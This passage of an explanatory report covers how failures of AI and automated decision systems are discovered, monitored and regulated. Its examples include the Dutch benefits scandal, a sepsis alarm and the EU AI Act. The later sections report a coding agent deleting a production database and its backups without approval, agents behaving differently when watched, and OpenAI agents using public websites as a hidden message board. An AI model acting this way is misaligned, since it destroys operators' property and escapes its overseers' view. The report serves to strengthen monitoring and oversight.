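Some of Claude Code's customers left, but Dutch parents could not take their claims to a different tax authority. Nolan notes that the customers could turn to OpenAI's rival product, and that Anthropic published its explanation on the day OpenAI released a new model.

But commercial pressure can also prolong a failure that customers enjoy. OpenAI released the flattering update because of its ratings and return visits. In October 2025, after OpenAI had introduced a safer model, the head of ChatGPT told staff that it was not connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Competition seems to speed up the repair of failures that annoy customers, which are also the ones they report.

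#### Institutional incentives

The Dutch tax authority received €25 million for extra checks on benefits and had to recoup that sum every year by reducing incorrect payments. Amnesty International argues that this encouraged officials to take back as much money as possible, whether or not the accusations were right. Michigan's penalties of up to four times the disputed amount could have had a similar effect, although the reviews contain no evidence that they influenced the agency's decisions.

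Incentives explain why organisations failed to act on warnings from credible insiders, which the victims' lack of proof cannot account for. A senior specialist inside the Dutch benefits department wrote the March 2017 memo, with access to the files and, unlike the victims, no need to prove that he or she was not a fraudster. The memo still had no effect. OpenAI's expert testers were also credible insiders, and the company overruled them because its figures looked good. Both organisations had been told about the problem, and the delay came from what they stood to lose by agreeing.

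How hard a failure is to correct also matters. OpenAI could restore an earlier version of its model in a day, but the Dutch government had to reverse a legal position that Dutch courts had upheld for years, and then pay compensation.

Four cases cannot separate these explanations, because in both slow cases the evidence was private, the agency had a financial reason to continue, and the victims could not go elsewhere. A useful comparison would be an agency with nothing to gain from its errors. The Dutch student-grant profile described earlier is a little closer to that comparison, because no single student could see the disparity, which lasted from 2012 to 2023, but that agency also had money to recover. The comparisons within companies are more informative, because the company, its customers and its commercial position stay roughly the same while the visibility of the fault changes. They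 suggest that visibility affects how soon people notice a failure, and that incentives have more influence on how long it then lasts.

### Failures without a case report

Case reports cover only failures that someone has discovered, which makes the typical time to discovery look shorter than it is. Suppose 100 failures began in 2020, and half take a month to discover while half take ten years. A researcher who collected case reports in 2026 would find only the first 50 and conclude that such failures are discovered within a month, while the other 50 were still causing harm.

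Discovered failures are also an unrepresentative sample. In all four of these cases, the operator eventually admitted at least part of the problem, and the two companies wrote the main technical accounts of their own mistakes. Outsiders can test only parts of those accounts. InfoQ reports, for example, that one user found the word limits still in Claude Code's instructions after Anthropic had announced their removal. Another user complained that the program handed tasks to a cheaper model more often than people expected, an issue that Anthropic's account does not discuss. That user pointed out that a person working with Claude notices a drop in quality, while an automated process may carry a mistake through three more tasks before anyone sees it.

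The cases also leave out wrongful refusals of loans and jobs. These are harder to detect than the Dutch and Michigan failures, where parents and claimants received demands for money over something they knew they had not done.

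## Monitoring for high-stakes use

A lender that wants to know about wrongly refused loans has to look for them, because the applicants have no false accusation to disprove or screenshot to post. Many organisations that use AI in high-stakes decisions don't routinely check for such errors.

### What practitioners report

Rao and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected the obstacles in *AI 800-4*, their March 2026 report. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops, with 33 experts from federal agencies, 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and 157 people from all these fields. (The three figures add up to 216, although the report gives a total of more than 250.) They also reviewed 87 papers that described the monitoring of real systems or proposed methods for it. From this material they derived six categories of monitoring,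 shown here with examples for a hospital's sepsis alarm:

| Category | Example for a sepsis alarm |
|---|---|
| Functionality | What share of sepsis cases does it flag? |
| Operational | Do scores arrive on time? |
| Human factors | Do nurses understand the alerts and act on them? |
| Security | Could an outsider tamper with it? |
| Compliance | Has the hospital filed the reports the law requires? |
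| Large-scale impacts | Does it change who gets care across a whole region? |

One major barrier was a lack of reliable ground truth. Participants also described logs scattered across many computers, a shortage of qualified staff, high costs and the absence of trusted standards. Some said incentives were weak because customers may not pay for monitoring and companies gain little from reporting their own incidents. Others raised the streetlight effect, the habit of looking where data are easy to get, as a lender does when it studies only its repayment records.

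Comments about how people interact with AI made up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the papers. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject. But they invited the participants to the two smaller workshops for their expertise, and nobody counted how many organisations had each problem. The evidence therefore helps identify obstacles but is a poor basis for estimating how common they are. It also concentrates on generative AI, so it is less useful to a lender than to a chatbot company.

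*Human by Design* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, cites a related BSI study, *The cost of AI failure*, which found that 75% of organisations had an AI failure in the past year but only 38% have an AI governance programme. IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026) describes a survey of 3,221 executives at large organisations in Europe and the Middle East, 80% of whom reported that an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) adds that 40% of the organisations with such an incident changed their AI governance policy in response.

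These surveys can capture only failures that somebody recognised and reported. A bank that never examines its refusals could truthfully report no failures, while one that checks them carefully would report many. Because the surveys count organisations, one with a single trivial mistake also counts the same as one with a thousand serious ones. BSI and IBM both sell services for managing AI risks, which gives them a reason to publicise the problem. The figure for governance programmes is more informative than the failure rate, because a business leader is likely to know whether the company has one. It was 24% in BSI's 2025 survey, so these programmes seem to be spreading, though most organisations still lack one.

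### Silent trials and staged release

A hospital can test a model on its own patients in a silent trial, also called shadow mode, in which the model scores every patient but the staff do not see the scores. The scores do not affect treatment, so the model's warnings cannot prevent the outcomes it predicts. In the earlier example, such prevention made a good alarm look bad. Doctors still treat patients they are worried about, so the hospital should count only scores from before that treatment began.

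A silent trial cannot show whether nurses would ignore the alerts. It is also less useful to a lender, because applicants the current process refuses still have no repayment record. A chatbot company can run a new version on copies of real questions and have experts compare the answers, but users never see the new answers, so they cannot react to them.

Staged release limits the harm a bad version can do before anyone notices. In the earlier example, a chatbot gave a million answers a day and its operator checked 10,000 of them. When the error rate doubled from 1% to 2%, there were about 800 extra failures in the two hours before the operator noticed. If the new version had instead been released to 1% of traffic and every one of its answers checked, the operator would have noticed just as quickly, after about eight extra failures.

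A staged release works only if the operator measures the right thing. OpenAI first tried its flattering GPT-4o update on a small group of users, and their approval of the answers encouraged the company to release it. A small first stage can also miss rare failures. If 10,000 answers contain no failures, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 3 in 10,000, or up to 300 failures a day for a system that gives a million answers a day.

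A hospital can introduce an alarm one ward at a time, in random order, and compare outcomes with those in wards that don't have it yet. This way, no doctor has to withhold a warning the system has already produced for a particular patient.

### Reviewing the patients the model did not flag

Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 patients in three months and its sepsis model flags 500 of them. Doctors confirm sepsis in 100 of the 500. No one has checked how many of the 9,500 unflagged patients had sepsis.

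The hospital picks 300 of the 9,500 at random and has clinicians read their records. They find three cases that the model missed, or 1% of the sample, which implies about 95 missed cases among all 9,500. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only three cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 20 to 275.

| | Missed cases | Share of all sepsis cases that the model flagged |
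|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 20 | 83% |
| Best estimate | 95 | 51% |
| High end of the range | 275 | 27% |

The range is wide, but it can still rule out some claims. If the vendor had promised that the model would catch 90% of cases, the hospital could reject that claim because the highest estimate is 83%. Without the review, the hospital would have known of 100 confirmed cases and no misses.

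A more precise estimate takes more reading time. At 20 minutes per record, reading 300 records takes 100 hours. Reading 1,200 would take 400 hours, and finding 12 missed cases among them would narrow the range to about 50 to 165. Even if reviewers found no missed cases in 300 records, up to about 95 could remain.

The hospital can also review a larger share of patients from the groups where it expects misses. Suppose 1,500 of the unflagged patients had scores just below the alarm level and 8,000 had low scores. Clinicians read 150 records from each group and find six missed cases in the first and none in the second. The first group's rate of 4% implies 60 missed cases among the 1,500. If the hospital instead combined the two samples and applied 6 in 300 to all 9,500 patients, it would get 190, more than three times too many, because patients just below the alarm level are overrepresented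 in the combined sample. The hospital still needs to check the low-scoring group, because finding no missed cases in 150 records is compatible with up to about 160 among the 8,000.

Clinicians should read the records without seeing the model's score, since automation bias could lead them to agree with it. They can find only what the records contain, so if a patient went home and became seriously ill elsewhere, the model may appear to have been right not to raise an alarm. Linking the sample to later admissions at other hospitals would catch some of these cases.

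A lender can review 300 refusals in the same way and find wrong addresses, misread incomes and applications that met its rules but were refused anyway. To learn which applicants would have repaid, it still has to grant some of the loans it would otherwise refuse.

### Testing the monitor and keeping usable logs

Reviewers also miss cases, and the hospital can measure how often by planting cases with known answers. It could mix 20 records of confirmed sepsis into the 300 without telling the reviewers which ones. If they recognise only 16 of the 20, they probably also miss about a fifth of the real cases, and the best estimate rises from 95 to about 119. Twenty planted cases give only a rough correction. They should be as difficult as the cases the model tends to miss, because obvious ones would make the reviewers look better than they are. Airports test screeners the same way, using software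 that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage.

An engineer can test an automated monitor by feeding it deliberately damaged data, such as a record with a blood test missing, and checking that the alarm reaches the person on duty. The test should cover the whole route because an error signal can get lost on the way, as often happened in the study of 22 incidents described at the start. The test cases also need labels that keep them out of real patients' records and the error statistics.

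To find the cause of a failure, investigators need a log that lets them reconstruct the decision. For each patient, a hospital would need to record the data exactly as the model received them, the model's version, the score, the alarm level in force, what appeared on the nurse's screen and what the nurse did. The medical record can't replace this log because it may have changed since the model produced the score. If a laboratory corrected a result two hours after the score, running the model on the corrected record could produce a different score, and an investigator might blame the model for a late or mistaken laboratory result.

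Such logs would have helped in several of the cases above. Dutch officials could not see what had produced a parent's risk score, and Anthropic's engineers had to separate the effects of three overlapping changes. But Rao and colleagues report that logs are hard to assemble when a system runs on many computers, and that detailed logs threaten privacy. Staff who use AI tools through personal accounts leave no record with their employer.

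### Deciding on the response beforehand

A monitor is of little use if its alarms lead to nothing. One of the NIST workshop participants complained that it was unclear what the plan was once someone had detected an anomaly. The Dutch benefits department had a clear internal warning in March 2017 and did not act on it. An organisation can make this less likely by writing down, before it knows the results, which finding will trigger which action and who must carry it out. The hospital that reviews 300 unflagged patients every quarter might adopt this rule:

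| Missed cases in 300 | Response |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | Continue |
| 6 to 9 | Review another 300 within a week and look for a cause |
| 10 or more | Suspend the model, return to the previous screening routine and inform the safety board the same day |

If the model's miss rate stays at 1% of unflagged patients, chance alone will produce six or more cases in a quarter about once every three years. The second review will expose most of these false alarms. If the rate doubles to 2%, the rule has a 56% chance of raising an alarm in any one quarter and an 80% chance within two. A hospital that found six months too slow would have to read more records.

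Suspending a model is not always safe. Nurses who have relied on an alarm for two years may no longer do the screening rounds it replaced, so the hospital has to maintain and practise the old routine. Few organisations seem to do this. In a survey by ISACA, an association for IT governance professionals, 71% of organisations had not run exercises for responding to an AI incident (Mascellino, *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*, 2026). In another ISACA poll, 56% of respondents were not sure how quickly they could switch off an AI system in a security incident (SC Media, *AI adoption outpaces governance, creating risks for businesses*, 2026).

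### Ethics of random exploration

Reviewing records exposes patients to little risk beyond the loss of some privacy, but approving random loan applicants or withholding random alarms changes what happens to people in order to learn something. The objection is that an institution has no right to risk someone's health or finances for the benefit of future patients and customers. In the earlier lending example, the lender approved 20 randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise have refused, and about five defaulted. Those five could end up with debts and damaged credit records that they would have avoided if the lender had refused them.

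One reply is that the existing policy harms people too, although nobody records it. The same lender had refused 300 people who would have repaid. Of the 20 who got a random loan, about 15 got credit they should already have had. This is a strong reason to run some kind of test, but it leaves open who should bear the risk, since the five or so who default are not the people who will benefit from a better model.

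It also matters whether the experiment adds to a patient's care or takes something away. Most patients would accept a randomly chosen extra blood test or examination, but withholding an alarm removes a warning that might have saved them. Suppose the hospital withheld 50 of its 500 alarms. About ten of those 50 patients would have sepsis. In the first Michigan audit of Epic's model, about 22% of the sepsis patients the model flagged were not already getting antibiotics in time. At that rate, about two of the ten would depend on the alarm. In return, the hospital would learn only that between 10% and 34% of flagged patients develop sepsis when nobody sees the alarm. That is very little information for the risk, and introducing the alarm ward by ward would produce more.

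Medical researchers defend random assignment when experts do not know which option is better. Experts may not know whether a new, unproven alarm helps patients. Before clinicians had acted on their own suspicions, the first version of Epic's model ranked patients no better than chance, so withholding its alarms would probably have done little harm. But the defence weakens as evidence accumulates, and a hospital that becomes convinced its alarm saves lives can no longer justify random assignment this way.

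Lenders and hospitals can also reduce the risk to each person. A lender might restrict the experiment to small loans and to applicants just below its threshold, although it would then learn nothing about people far below it. It could also promise to forgive the debt of anyone who defaults. Borrowers who knew this in advance might be less careful to repay, which would distort the measurement, but hiding the promise makes it harder to claim they gave informed consent. Asking every applicant for permission avoids the secrecy, but the sample would then include only people who agreed. These compromises don't remove the objection entirely, but they make exploration easier to defend for a small loan than for a sepsis alarm.

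### Notice, appeals and outside evaluators

Affected people know things that a reviewer can't find in a file, such as whether they ever lived at the address on record. A useful notice states that an automated system was used in the decision, which facts it used, and how to get a person to review the decision. Any deadline should start when they receive the notice. This would have protected the people in Michigan who didn't hear about a fraud finding in time.

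The operator should record how many people appeal, why appeals succeed and which version of the model made each decision. Ten successful appeals about the same misread document are easier to recognise as one fault when they are listed together. The same reviewers should also examine a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed, as in the insurance example.

All these practices leave the operator in charge of the evidence about its own failures. Rao and colleagues quote a participant who asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures. Outside evaluators are one answer, but they need enough access. Rao and colleagues cite an experiment in which several teams tried to find a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team that lacked them failed.

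As another participant pointed out, outside evaluations are also often done only once, so they can miss a fault that begins later. Embedding evaluators in a company, with nearly the same access as its own staff, lets them follow a system as it changes, and some leading AI developers have begun to do this. The evaluators' independence depends on the terms of the arrangement. If the company can veto a report, redact whatever it considers confidential or end the contract after unfavourable findings, readers have little reason to trust a favourable report.

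An AI developer's own evaluators still cannot see what happens when customers use its models. The developer may not know that a hospital uses its model to rank patients, or what happened to those patients. The hospital therefore needs its own evaluators, with access to patients' outcomes. New York City's Local Law 144 shows the risk of requiring outside audits while leaving the auditor and the employer largely to decide on access and evidence.

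### Checks on agents before they act

Quarterly reviews are too slow for an AI agent. *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and all its backups in nine seconds in April 2026, with no human approval step. An alarm a minute later would have been too late to prevent the deletion, so actions like this need to be checked before they run.

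Checking every action equally strictly would make the agent too slow to be useful, so the operator can adjust the check to how much harm an action could do and how easily someone could undo it:

| Action | Possible harm | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Read a public web page | Slight | Log it |
| Edit a separate copy of some code | Easy to undo | Automatic tests, with random review later |
| Email a customer | Limited, but hard to take back | Automatic check and a short delay |
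| Delete a database or make a large payment | Severe and perhaps permanent | Approval from a person who can see exactly what will happen |

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 200 are irreversible. An automatic checker that wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions would cause about 100 interruptions a day if it checked every action, but only about two if it checked just the irreversible ones. A person can examine two requests a day properly, but would soon start approving 100 out of habit, for the same reasons that human reviewers are unreliable elsewhere.

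The operator can also make more actions reversible. If the company keeps a backup that the agent has no permission to delete, or if deletion takes effect only after 24 hours, the company can recover from a mistaken command. Limiting the agent's permissions also still works when the checker fails to recognise a dangerous action.

Checks on single actions can miss harm that builds up over many of them. An agent may be doing its job when it copies one customer's details into a message, but if it does this 5,000 times, it is leaking the whole database, so some monitor has to look at the sequence of actions. Agents may also behave differently when they can tell that someone is watching or testing them, so planted tests have to resemble ordinary work. Some monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but this check is becoming less reliable.

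### What the law requires

#### European Union

The EU's AI Act requires broad monitoring of high-risk systems, which include many used in credit, hiring and public benefits. Article 72 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities.

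Companies do not yet have to meet most of these obligations. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, 2026, amended the Act to postpone the main high-risk rules. They now apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The postponement covers the chapter that classifies systems as high-risk and sets their requirements. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, but they apply only to high-risk systems, so in practice they have no effect until the classification rules apply. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, also treats the high-risk reporting duty as not yet in effect.

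The amendment also dropped a planned compulsory template for monitoring plans. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the European Commission must instead publish guidance with a template by September 2, 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. Providers will still need a monitoring system and a plan.

Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An organisation that uses the system must monitor it and immediately tell the provider about any serious incident it identifies. These deadlines all start when someone becomes aware of the incident, so they limit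 the delay in reporting a failure but not the time it takes to notice one. The duty to monitor under Article 72 is meant to cover that earlier period, but it has no comparable deadline.

#### United States

The main federal rules for high-impact AI apply to government agencies. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. It gave agencies a year to introduce minimum safeguards or stop using such systems. Agencies must test each system before use, assess its impact, monitor it continuously, train the people who oversee it and, where appropriate, offer those affected human review and a chance to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing for a particular system. The memorandum does not bind private lenders or employers,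 and it would not cover a state system such as Michigan's MiDAS.

The Food and Drug Administration relies heavily on reports of harm and malfunction, which have the weaknesses for AI described in the earlier section. Manufacturers normally have 30 days to file a report after learning of the event. They can also submit a predetermined change control plan, which sets out how they intend to update a device and test each update. Once the agency has authorised the plan, they can make those changes without a new application. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency recommended that manufacturers plan how to monitor an AI device's performance after sale, but such guidance is not binding. Some software that supports doctors' decisions does not legally count as a medical device, so the agency's device rules do not cover it.

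California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the AI models trained with the most computing power. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law is aimed at disasters and does not cover errors such as a wrongly refused loan.

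#### Failures below the thresholds

The AI Act also sets a high threshold. A serious incident must lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Illegal discrimination by a hiring system could qualify, but lawful rejections made in error normally would not, even if the system made thousands of them.

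Hennis, who works for a training company, gives an example involving agents. On September 5, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that a large group of its agents had written to several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, and used them as a message board. Reuters reported that company officials had known for weeks. OpenAI said that it needed to disclose more about such behaviour and that the industry had no clear standard for doing so. Hennis concludes that the event probably fits none of the four kinds of harm in the AI Act, though no regulator has ruled on it.

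Operators can keep a register of incidents that has a much lower threshold than the law's and includes near misses. Suppose nurses noticed the symptoms in time in 90 of the 95 sepsis patients whom the hospital's model missed, and all 90 recovered fully. At most five cases might qualify as serious harm. They would be spread over three months and several wards, so each could look like bad luck. A register of every missed case that the reviews found might show that most of the patients had arrived at night, when blood results reached the model two hours late.
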